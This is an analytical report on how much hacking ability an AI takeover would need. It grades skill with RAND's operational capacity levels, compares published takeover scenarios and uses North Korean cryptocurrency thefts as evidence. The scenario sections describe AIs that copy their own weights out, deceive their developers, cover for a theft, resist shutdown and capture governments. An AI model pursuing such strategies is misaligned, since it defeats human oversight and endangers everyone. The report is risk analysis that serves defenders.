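# How Much Hacking Ability an AI Takeover Needs: Gathering Resources Versus Disabling Human Opposition

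## Two uses of hacking in AI takeover scenarios, and how skill is graded

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the future from humans, against the wishes of the people who built and run those systems. Accounts of how this might happen often rely on hacking, meaning entering computer systems without permission, because computers are the part of the world that software can reach directly. Hacking serves two very different purposes in these accounts. The AI may use it to gather resources, such as money, computing power and access to other people's networks, or to disable the people and institutions that could fight back.

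Two invented cases show how far apart the jobs are.

Suppose an AI system has copied itself out of the company that trained it and needs somewhere to run. It breaks into a cryptocurrency exchange, steals $40 million and rents servers in five countries through shell companies. The exchange notices the same afternoon and calls the police, but that may not matter much if the AI moves the money before anyone freezes it. The theft does not weaken any army or power company.

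If an AI system had only hacking to make sure that nobody could ever switch it off, it would have to stop every army that could bomb its data centres and every power company that could cut their supply, and keep all of them stopped. An air force that got its radios working again on the third day could still bomb the data centres, and engineers could still drive to a substation and open the breakers by hand.

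The exchange theft is *resource-gathering hacking*, which is intrusion that yields money, computing power, data or access for later use. The attack on armies and power companies is *decisive hacking*, which is intrusion that must itself remove humanity's ability to resist. An intrusion in a takeover story is decisive only if people could not fight back after it worked exactly as planned, even if nothing else followed. Otherwise, something else in the story has to remove their ability to resist.

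Military writers make a similar distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) separates tactical cyber operations from strategic ones, which have broad and sustained effects. Decisive hacking has to do more than cause such effects, because a country can suffer them and still have an army.

### Disempowerment and the people who would resist it

*Disempowerment* here means that humans as a whole permanently lose the ability to decide what happens, including the ability to shut AI systems down. Some of the literature on losing control of AI sets a lower bar. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts anything that stops a person or a government from setting goals, so a cabinet that cannot meet because the trains and phones are down has lost control until they are working again. The paper cites a similar case from December 2025, when an AI agent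 called Kiro deleted and rewrote an Amazon Web Services environment, causing a regional outage of over 13 hours. It is reasonable to call this a loss of control, but it falls far short of disempowerment because the service was restored.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets aside passive loss of control, which requires no hacking: people adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily that their own control weakens. For active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine the measures that restrain it, the report lists candidate capabilities such as deception and self-replication, but says experts disagree on which combination or level an AI would need. Part of that disagreement is over how much hacking ability is necessary.

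*Human opposition* means the governments, armed forces, companies and engineers able to find, isolate, cut off or destroy a hostile AI's hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes what an emergency response could involve, including finding the physical machines a rogue AI is running on, shutting down the data centre that holds them, and making cloud providers, online banks and freelance-work sites check who their customers are so that the AI cannot buy access to more machines. In the paper's optimistic case, the AI runs in a few data centres that are easy to locate. In its pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and tracking them down could be effectively impossible. Human opposition can therefore fail because an attacker has disabled it or because it is intact but cannot find its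 target, and only the first requires decisive hacking.

A single intrusion can serve both uses. Access to a power company's network is a resource while the intruder keeps it hidden, and it becomes a weapon when the intruder cuts the power. After that it is probably *burned access*, a way in or a technique that the attacker loses because using it revealed it to the defender. A ransomware gang makes money through disruption, by locking a victim's files and selling back the key. Stolen money can also pay for the tools of a decisive attack. The same code can therefore fall under either use, depending on what the plan needs from the intrusion.

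This also means that the minimum hacking skill needed for a takeover depends on what else the AI has, so a claim about that minimum is incomplete without a description of the AI's other resources. An AI with a steady lawful income doesn't need to rob an exchange. An AI that a utility has already put in charge of its control software can cut the power without breaking into anything. An AI with a human army on its side might need to disable a rival's radar for only one evening, which is a far smaller task than keeping every army on Earth helpless permanently.

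### The parts of an intrusion

An imaginary attack on a regional electricity company illustrates most of the terms. The intruder starts from a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its setup that lets an outsider do things the owner never intended. The vendor may have published a fix that the company has not installed. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed. The name means that at most zero days have passed since the vendor discovered the flaw, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft.

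An intruder who gets in once but then loses access gains little, so they need a *foothold*, which is continuing unauthorised access to a system. From a foothold in the company's office computers, the intruder looks for a route to its *operational technology* (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, pipelines and factories. If the OT is behind an *air gap*, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world, attack code has to be carried in another way, such as on a USB stick or a visiting technician's laptop.

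Attacks also differ in their effect. A *disruptive* effect stops a system until someone restores it. For example, a *wiper*, which is malicious software that erases the data on the machines it reaches, is disruptive if the company can reinstall those machines from backups. A *destructive* effect breaks equipment that the owner must replace, as when false commands drive a turbine until it tears itself apart. The difference matters a lot for takeover, because disruption lasts only until a repair crew finishes its work, and that crew is part of the human opposition.

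### RAND's five levels of operational capacity

Arguments about hacking ability need a more precise measure than "good at hacking." RAND proposed five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes an operation roughly as capable as a given number of people with a given amount of time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which the table below condenses.

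| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
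| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but much better access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
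| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that the levels grade operations, not actors, so the same state can work at several levels. By RAND's definitions, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Each level's budget covers a single operation and excludes whatever the attacker already owns. RAND warns that one more attack costs a well-equipped state far less than building the capability from scratch.

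The steps between levels are uneven. OC3 and OC4 both have budgets of $100,000 per person, while OC5 has $1 million per person. As defined, OC4 looks like OC3 with ten times the staff, more time and state backing. OC5 also has knowledge that the public field lacks and access that took decades to build, neither of which would come from adding more of the same staff.

*Skilled-human-team level* here means the quality of work that a well-funded human hacking team achieves, which this report treats as OC3 to OC4, but not OC5. This range is wide, and its upper limit is unclear. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about what those at OC4 and OC5 can do. Many of the national-security experts among them also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders probably underestimate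 what attackers at the top of the scale can do.

Some authors use a related term, the *highly autonomous cyber-capable agent*, or HACCA. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, forecasts when such agents might arrive and defines them as AI systems that can conduct multi-stage hacking campaigns on their own at a level comparable to top criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers. An article in Just Security sets the minimum at the work of roughly tens of experienced hackers over several months with at least a million dollars, which is a similar level. The term also requires autonomy, so an AI that matches a good team only while a good human steers it would not qualify.

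RAND built its scale to think about theft, so applying it to takeover scenarios requires caution. Murray and colleagues extended it to other attacks in nine risk models, pairing OC3 with ransomware, OC4 with sabotage of infrastructure, and OC5, the most capable level, with espionage. A high level means that an operation is hard to stop, but such an operation may not be decisive. Murray and colleagues also express all harm in dollars a year, which suits insurers and regulators, but no dollar figure marks the point at which people lose the ability to resist.

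### Quality and quantity

An AI system that only matches one good human team could still be a very different opponent, because anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of it. *Quality* is what one operation can achieve against one defended target, and *quantity* is how many operations run at once. As an example of human quantity, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in all of 2011.

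Murray and colleagues build this separation into their models. They estimate yearly harm from four factors, which in the simplest case multiply together:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

AI can raise any of the four. The gain is called "efficacy uplift" when AI raises the chance of success, "volume uplift" when it raises the number of attacks, and "target uplift" when it brings larger and better-defended victims within reach. Volume uplift is a gain in quantity, while the other two are gains in quality.

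An attacker that makes many attempts can look more skilled than it is if only its successes are counted. RAND's feasibility scores for different kinds of attack describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. An attack with a 1% chance of working, tried 100 times, succeeds at least once about 63% of the time if the attempts are independent, but the figure is lower if they tend to fail together. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) observes that worms and botnets already scale extremely well but keep repeating the same technique, so a defence that stops one attempt will typically stop them all. The risk it describes is AI agents creative enough to vary each attack or learn from the last one. Copies of one model might well share habits and blind spots, in which case a thousand copies would be less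 likely to succeed at least once than a thousand independent attackers of the same skill.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that extra attempts also make attackers more likely to be discovered, and that each discovery can help defenders trace the attack to its source and take down the machines behind it.

RAND's levels partly combine quality and quantity, since a hundred people working for a year is an amount of labour. AI copies working together on one target could plausibly move from OC3 towards OC4, because much of the difference between those levels is staff, but it is less clear that they could reach OC5 the same way. Sulmeyer names three things that have kept cyber operations from having strategic effects: attackers cannot predict results with confidence, they must work through complex classification rules, and they cannot assemble enough experts.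 He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. Classification rules would not bind an AI acting on its own account. But if an agent is bad at predicting what an attack will do to an unfamiliar network, its copies will be too. Holding AI hacking at skilled-human-team level therefore means fixing the quality of each operation and letting the number of operations vary.

### What each kind of evidence can test

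*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI might cause catastrophe, distinguishes evidence that a harmful mechanism exists from evidence that the mechanism could reach a permanent endpoint. Evidence about hacking and takeover needs the same distinction.

Written takeover scenarios can be used to check whether a chain of steps is coherent and to see what hacking is used for, but they cannot establish that any step is feasible. Evidence of feasibility has to come from what people have done. The record of theft is direct evidence about resource-gathering, because it shows what human teams of roughly known skill have managed to steal and keep. The record of state sabotage provides similar evidence about disruption and destruction, but states have reasons to hold back, including the risk of retaliation, so it shows only the minimum they could do.

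Strategic theory addresses whether damage makes a government give in or lose a war. It mostly concerns human attackers who want territory or concessions and expect to live alongside the loser afterwards. An AI system seeking permanent disempowerment may want neither territory nor concessions. Real blackouts show how people cope without power or phones, but they are weaker evidence about a blackout in which an intelligent attacker keeps undoing the repairs. Published designs of isolated military systems can show whether an intruder has any plausible way in, though secrecy hides both flaws and safeguards.

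Researchers can use probability models to test how a plan's odds change with the number of targets, the failure rate and the risk of detection. The results are only as reliable as the inputs, some of which are guesses when the event has no precedent.

Tests and incidents involving AI systems are the only direct evidence of how well AI hacks. The main worry with this evidence is realism. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI has become too capable for the simpler test settings, and that useful assessments probably now need live defenders who can notice and counter an attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend partly on how good the defenders are. Incidents outside the laboratory can involve real defenders without that expense, but nobody controls the conditions, and the public learns only about incidents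 that someone detected and chose to disclose.

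## What published takeover scenarios ask of hacking

Published takeover scenarios show what their authors believe an AI would need. In most of the detailed ones, the AI hacks to get computers it can run on and uses other means, often a biological weapon, to defeat people.

Of these scenarios, Holden Karnofsky's assumes the least capable AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that systems only about as capable as people could still defeat everyone if there were enough of them. If training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second, the hardware used for training could supply 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky argues that a population that size, working together against people, could earn money, buy more hardware and develop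 weapons until it outmatched the rest of the world.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) gradually take over its research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. People lose in one of the story's two endings, called "race". *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a later story from the same group, gives OpenBrain two close American competitors and has Agent-4 resist shutdown. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic.

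### Somewhere to run

To escape its makers' control, an AI needs a copy of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, on hardware its makers cannot switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how Sable, the AI in their scenario, does this. According to SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable might get its eight-terabyte file out by exploiting corporate spies, by hacking, or by hiding the data in legitimate transfers. It then gets 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Some of these methods need little or no hacking. The plot therefore requires only the hacking skill needed for the easiest route that works, which could be fairly little.

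Karnofsky also gives his AIs more than one option. They need a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers without fear of shutdown, and human allies could rent it for them. They could also find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and pretend to do ordinary work while doing something else. If people have kept AI scarce, a single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then grow by earning money and renting more servers. Karnofsky's impression is that reasonably competent people can find many such holes, which would put these break-ins at around OC2 or OC3.

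In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, although nobody knows how well it would do this over several weeks. Agent-2 never tries this in the story. In the story's major theft, human spies working for Chinese intelligence use an insider's administrator credentials to steal Agent-2, taking about 4% of the model from each of roughly 25 servers in under two hours. The planners expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security.

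In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 treats copying itself out as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful allies. But OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for much of its cybersecurity, so Agent-4 lets the next Chinese theft succeed and covers the tracks. Once running at DeepCent, it copies its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers, and later leaks them to the public. The story describes Agent-4 as vastly better at hacking than top human experts, but its most important escape depends more on the job OpenBrain gave it than on that skill.

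### Dean's estimates of the skill needed

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, measures an AI's hacking ability mainly by its *hacking horizon*. An AI with a 400-hour horizon can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team 400 hours, at no greater cost. The supplement also estimates how many top experts the AI could replace on tasks of a given length.

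The forecast covers three kinds of lost control. In *partial subversion*, an AI runs unmonitored work on its company's computers, and people can regain control only by shutting those machines down entirely. In *full subversion*, the AI also controls the off switches, so people would have to intervene physically. In *self-exfiltration*, the AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where it is supposed to stay. The table gives Dean's figures for OpenBrain's best model.

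| | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Top experts replaced on 200-hour tasks | Fewer than 1 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Chance of partial subversion | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of full subversion | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of self-exfiltration | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Slowdown of DeepCent's research through sabotage | 3% | 10% | 40% |

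We can roughly compare these figures with RAND's levels by labour alone. Ten experts working for a month is somewhat less labour than an OC3 operation. Six thousand experts working for a month is about five times the labour of OC4 but well short of OC5. The expert figures are probably too high, because Dean calculates them from the hacking horizon, which allows the AI to fail half the time, but defines them by a 95% success rate. This comparison also leaves out the knowledge and access that distinguish OC5.

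The odds of subversion and escape rest on little evidence. They start from a January 2025 poll of ten workshop participants, whose answers suggested that an AI in a data centre secured against OC4 attackers would need a horizon of about 271 days to take over its own server and 303 days to escape. Dean then lowered the odds to allow for better security. For example, the poll implied a 50% chance that DeepCent's best model could escape in December 2027, and Dean cut this to 10%.

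The sabotage row is the most relevant to decisive hacking. By December 2027, OpenBrain's AI has a hacking horizon 50 times as long as DeepCent's, and the US is using it to attack DeepCent. DeepCent's AI still speeds up its research 200-fold after the 40% slowdown, because China has moved the work to an air-gapped site. So Dean assumes an attacker far beyond any human team and still does not expect it to stop one well-prepared project. However, DeepCent has strong AI to help with its defence, which people facing a takeover might not have.

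### How people lose

In the race ending of AI 2027, hardly anyone gets a chance to fight the AI, and the steps it takes to gain power and kill people don't involve breaking into a network. It uses planning and persuasion to keep its rollout going smoothly, its opponents lose credibility, and the US government becomes too captured to shut it down. The US builds robots for the AI, and once there are enough of them, the AI releases a bioweapon. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a critical essay, quotes the passage, in which a dozen slow-acting biological weapons infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

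Sable's story also includes a global pandemic that comes in several waves. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes accompanying a video retelling of the book, quotes a passage in which Sable builds a specialised version of itself for biomedicine.

At the end of Karnofsky's scenario, AIs might hack computers worldwide until they can disable or control most of other people's equipment. They might also build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, develop weapons such as bioweapons, or combine these methods. The listing for the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) similarly includes cyberattacks that take over physical infrastructure, along with bioweapon threats, robot armies and deals with countries that cooperate.

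The critical essay argues that the bioweapon is far from certain to work, partly because both sides would have powerful AI. It also proposes that individuals should have AI systems loyal to them. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make AI loyal to anyone.

That disagreement also matters for hacking, because AI systems would probably do much of the defenders' security work. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that AIs could take control of human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs "helping" those people. Breaking into an army's computers is much easier when the AIs securing them cooperate with the attacker.

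### The steps by use and level

The levels below are rough estimates based on RAND's definitions, and they are roughest where an AI starts as an insider in the organisation it attacks.

| Scenario, and what defeats people | Step that uses hacking | Use | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes: weapons, military equipment, mass infiltration or a mix | Hide unauthorised work on the company's own servers | Resource-gathering | OC3, as an insider |
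| | Break into enough servers for a few copies | Resource-gathering | OC2 to OC3 |
| | Infiltrate computers worldwide and disable or control most equipment | Decisive | Beyond OC5 in breadth |
| | Take control of human weapons | Decisive if it reaches enough of them | OC5, or less with help from defenders' AI |
| *AI 2027*, race ending: captured government, robots, then a bioweapon | Agent-2 could break into AI servers and copy itself, but does not | Resource-gathering | OC3 |
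| | Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2 | Resource-gathering, by humans | OC4 to OC5 |
| | The US attacks DeepCent's computers, with little immediate effect | Sabotage of a rival | OC5 |
| AI Futures Project: Agent-4 seeks power through governments that agree to run it | Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal it | Resource-gathering | OC4 to OC5 for the hackers; OC3 for the insider |
| | Copy itself to mining farms and small clouds | Resource-gathering | OC3 |
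| | Reach infrastructure and military technology, by hacking if necessary | Either | OC4 to OC5 |
| Sable: a pandemic | Steal its own weights | Resource-gathering | OC3 to OC4 |
| | Get the use of 2,000 GPUs | Resource-gathering | OC2 to OC3 |
| | Break into Galvanic and replace a new model's weights | Resource-gathering | OC3 to OC4 |
| *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*: threats, robot armies and allied countries | Take over physical infrastructure | Possibly decisive | OC4 to OC5 per target |

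Full subversion in Dean's forecast is hard to classify, but it fits better under resource-gathering than under disabling human opposition. The AI gains computers and some time, and it disables the ordinary way of switching it off, but people could still cut the building's power or bomb it.

Sable's copies break into Galvanic, which is making a smaller model, and replace that model's weights with ones Sable prefers. They steal nothing, but Sable gains a model that Galvanic believes is its own, so the break-in counts as access for later use.

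The worldwide infiltration in Karnofsky's essay is the only step in the table that would clearly be decisive. It is also the vaguest, because Karnofsky does not describe how the AIs would do it. No single RAND level fits it, since it would take a huge number of operations against armies, power companies and telephone networks, with few failures. Karnofsky offers it as one of several ways the AIs could win, so his argument does not depend on it.

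### Stories that rely on hacking to win

One can imagine a takeover in which hacking is decisive. Suppose an AI-driven virus spreads to nearly every computer and phone on Earth. Engineers wipe the machines and patch every known hole, but the virus finds new ones and reinfects the machines, so people permanently lose the use of digital technology.

This requires an endless supply of new vulnerabilities, including in machines that engineers rebuild from scratch and keep offline. Even that might not be enough, because the virus runs on hardware that needs electricity and spare parts, and people without working phones can still destroy transformers. Unless the AI has robots or human helpers to maintain and guard its machines, its opponents may only have to wait for those machines to fail.

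In another scenario, the attacker leaves the power on and puts malware on most of a country's phones. The attacker uses it to track everyone important, block calls from ministers and generals, send fake orders in their voices and threaten officials who hesitate. Most people carry on as usual while their government stops working. The attacker does not have to destroy anything, and this is probably a more realistic aim than shutting down every power grid.

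However, the plan also depends on people. Police officers have to obey the fake orders and arrest the right people, and somebody has to run the country afterwards. An invading state could send its own officials and troops, but an AI would have to recruit people or build robots. Keeping the malware hidden on millions of devices would also be very difficult, even for an OC5 team, because one careful technician with an infected phone could expose it.

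### Hacking compared with persuasion, secrecy and coordination

People on online forums sometimes argue about whether hacking is the most important ability for an AI takeover, and some compare it with other abilities. They rank hacking above secrecy because secrecy often depends on fake accounts and stolen money. They also rank it above coordination between AI systems, which cannot disempower anyone by itself, because hacking can at least take control of things. Persuasion compares better with hacking, because an AI could steer politics or research without breaking into anything. Destructive weapons may not need hacking either. These people usually conclude that a takeover would need a mix of abilities, with hacking among the most important.

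The comparison between hacking and secrecy is weak because each depends on the other. Hacking can help an AI stay hidden, but a foothold in a hacked system is useless if the defender finds it. An AI could also stay hidden lawfully, for example by having a human partner rent its servers.

The comparison of hacking with coordination tests only whether coordination can defeat people by itself. It can't, but in most of these scenarios neither can hacking. Karnofsky's whole argument requires AI systems to work together. Otherwise, many of the several hundred million AI copies he describes might be working for the people trying to stop the rest.

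A better test of whether a scenario depends on an ability is to remove that ability and check whether the takeover still succeeds. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the government would still hand over the robots if the AI could not hack, but officials would probably notice the danger and shut the AI down if it could not deceive or persuade anyone. In the AI Futures Project story, by contrast, Agent-4 might not survive the shutdown order in October 2027 without the theft and the hidden copies, so it needs hacking, but only to keep running.

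This test also shows that human hackers can make a takeover more likely without intending to help an AI. That possibility is often missing from the forum argument when the AI is assumed to be the hacker. The Chinese theft of Agent-2, for example, intensifies the race between the two countries, which is a large part of why OpenBrain keeps going.

### Detail and likelihood

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is useful even when each one is unlikely. Adding detail quickly lowers the odds. If a plot has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working once the previous ones have, the whole plot has only a 33% chance of working.

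*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it calls its scenario one of many possible futures and says its forecasts after 2026 are much less well grounded. Tabletop exercises can reveal a decision the writers forgot, but they can't show that a hack would get through a real company's defences.

Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs could avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative" and offers its steps as examples. His broader worry is that people should not count on any particular way of stopping a huge, coordinated population of AIs. This is reasonable, since a real attacker would not have to follow these steps and might find a better route. Even if Sable could never steal enough cryptocurrency, for example, it could try bank fraud. The 33% in the example above is therefore the chance that one particular plot works, and the chance that any plot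 works could be higher.

But the reply "it would find another way" can be used against any criticism of any scenario, so it needs some limit. One way to limit it is to look for needs that many routes to takeover share. AI in Context did something like this in its retelling of the Sable story, which removes several abilities that today's models lack, such as thinking as a single mind spread across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. AI in Context concluded that a risky scenario does not necessarily require a major breakthrough in AI design.

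Agreement between the stories is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers read each other's work and two of the four detailed stories come from the same group. Still, in all four, the AIs have somewhere to run that the AIs' developers can't easily shut down. Defenders could try to make such places harder to get. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, suggests radically improving the internet's security so that AIs have fewer places to hide their code.

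## North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts as a record of hacking for money

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, pays for some of its computers with stolen cryptocurrency. North Korea's hackers have made money from this kind of theft for about a decade, and their record is the best evidence of how much human hacking teams can steal and keep.

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a *blockchain*, a public ledger of owners and payments that many computers maintain together. Anyone with a coin's *private key*, a long secret number, can spend the coin, and no bank can reverse the payment. Exchanges hold the keys to billions of dollars of customers' coins. North Korea began stealing from exchanges as banks tightened their controls after thefts such as the one from Bangladesh Bank in 2016.

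### Yearly totals

Most published figures come from companies that trace cryptocurrency for banks and police. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* gives the 2025 count from one of these companies, Chainalysis, and the increase since 2024. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* has the newest count for 2026.

| Period | Stolen by North Korean hackers | Who counted |
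|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $660 million | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | About $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | At least $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | About $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

Investigators try to identify the thieves by following the coins through the public ledger and looking for wallets or laundering habits known from earlier cases. They also compare the malware and the trick that got the thieves in with those used in earlier thefts. Governments can also use secret intelligence. After the 2022 theft of about $625 million from Ronin, a service that moves coins between blockchains, the method and the laundering suggested that North Korea was responsible. The US Treasury confirmed this three weeks later by putting the thieves' wallet on its sanctions list.

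Investigators can misidentify the thieves, especially early on. In at least five large exchange thefts, they first suspected an employee because the thieves knew so much about the company. North Korea denies all the accusations, and Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) quotes its foreign ministry calling them "absurd slander".

Chainalysis counted $6.75 billion in North Korean thefts up to the end of 2025, while TRM's figures imply about $5.4 billion for 2017 to 2025. Each firm makes its own judgement about doubtful cases, and firms also differ on how many small thefts they include and which date's prices they use to value the coins in dollars. Outsiders can't easily compare the lists of thefts. Chainalysis declined to tell The Record which 2025 thefts it had included beyond the best-known ones.

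Percentages vary even more, because they depend on which thefts the firm includes in the total. Chainalysis blames North Korea for about 60% of all cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, but for 76% of the value stolen from exchanges and other services, a total that excludes thefts from personal wallets.

Matching figures may not be independent either. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted $2.02 billion stolen in 2025, up 51% on the year before. Chainalysis had published the same two numbers five months earlier.

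### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai cryptocurrency exchange, by hacking one of its suppliers first. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

Bybit kept the coins in a *cold wallet*, meaning one whose keys stay off the internet, and several employees had to approve each transfer. They did this through a web page that belonged to another company, Safe{Wallet}. The fullest account of what happened next is in CertiK's *Skynet DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, whose publisher is a company that checks the security of cryptocurrency software. (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's official name.)

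The thieves first broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, where investigators later found malicious files among the downloads. From there they reached the company's cloud account and changed the page that Bybit's staff used. Seventeen days after the first break-in, the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer that sent the coins to the thieves.

Safe{Wallet} required a second proof of identity at login, but the thieves had stolen credentials from a session that had already passed that step. Nothing stopped the altered page from reaching a customer. Bybit required several people to approve a transfer, but this did not help because they were all looking at the same false page. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which safeguards that look separate fail together because they share one component. If one employee had checked the transfer on an independent device,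 the theft might have failed.

### The largest thefts of 2026

In April 2026, North Korean hackers stole $285 million from Drift, an exchange that runs mostly on automated software, and about $291 million from KelpDAO, a similar service. The Drift theft took six months to prepare. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the hackers used intermediaries who were not North Korean and had complete professional identities. These people went to conferences, befriended Drift's contributors and deposited millions of dollars. The hackers then gained administrative control, switched off the limits on withdrawals and emptied the exchange within minutes.

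In September, thieves took $387 million from the exchange Bitget, which blamed North Korea. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor two days later.

It is still unclear how the thieves got into Binance. The company first pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance later found "additional points of breach", and that the attackers' tools destroyed themselves and their traces during the theft. *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that investigators were looking at software flaws but had not confirmed that the thieves used any.

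The theft was worth about 22% of North Korea's GDP for 2025, but The Block's *Binance*, an analysis of the incident, puts the loss at 4.4% of the exchange's holdings. Binance covered it with company funds and began reopening withdrawals three days later. Stealing money is a very poor way to disable human opposition if even the largest theft on record could not close the exchange for a week.

### How a few thefts make most of the money

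TRM attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea. The five largest brought in $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total, and Binance alone accounts for half. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each, close to the hypothetical $40 million theft at the start of this report.

North Korea's hackers are more effective than other cryptocurrency thieves, but by much less than CertiK's often-cited totals for 2025 suggest, because much of the difference comes from a single theft, from Bybit. CertiK counted 656 incidents that year and attributed 79 of them (12%) to North Korea, along with $2.06 billion of the $3.4 billion stolen (about 60%). Without Bybit, North Korea still has 12% of the incidents but only about 29% of the losses. Its other 78 thefts averaged about $7 million, compared with $2.3 million for everyone else's.

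The same caution applies to the growth in the average theft. In The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026), Chainalysis puts the average loss per North Korean attack at $50.65 million in 2021 and $185.65 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM's, that average implies about 40 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the others would average around $27 million, less than in 2021.

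An AI that stole at this level could therefore expect irregular income. Most successful thefts would bring in millions or tens of millions of dollars, and it might wait years for one worth a billion. This irregularity matters less if the AI needs only enough money to rent some servers.

### Laundering, and how much of the money is lost

After the theft, the thieves still have to move the coins faster than others can block them, because everyone can see on the ledger where the coins went.

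A *stablecoin* is a token that a company issues and promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The company can also freeze it. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that issuers and other partners froze close to $3 billion of the Binance money within a day. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer to freeze them, which helps explain why the thieves rushed to convert what they had into ether.

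By late November, the US had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, about 46% of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026). Freezing money is only the first step in returning it, and the Justice Department was still asking a court for $1.1 billion of that sum.

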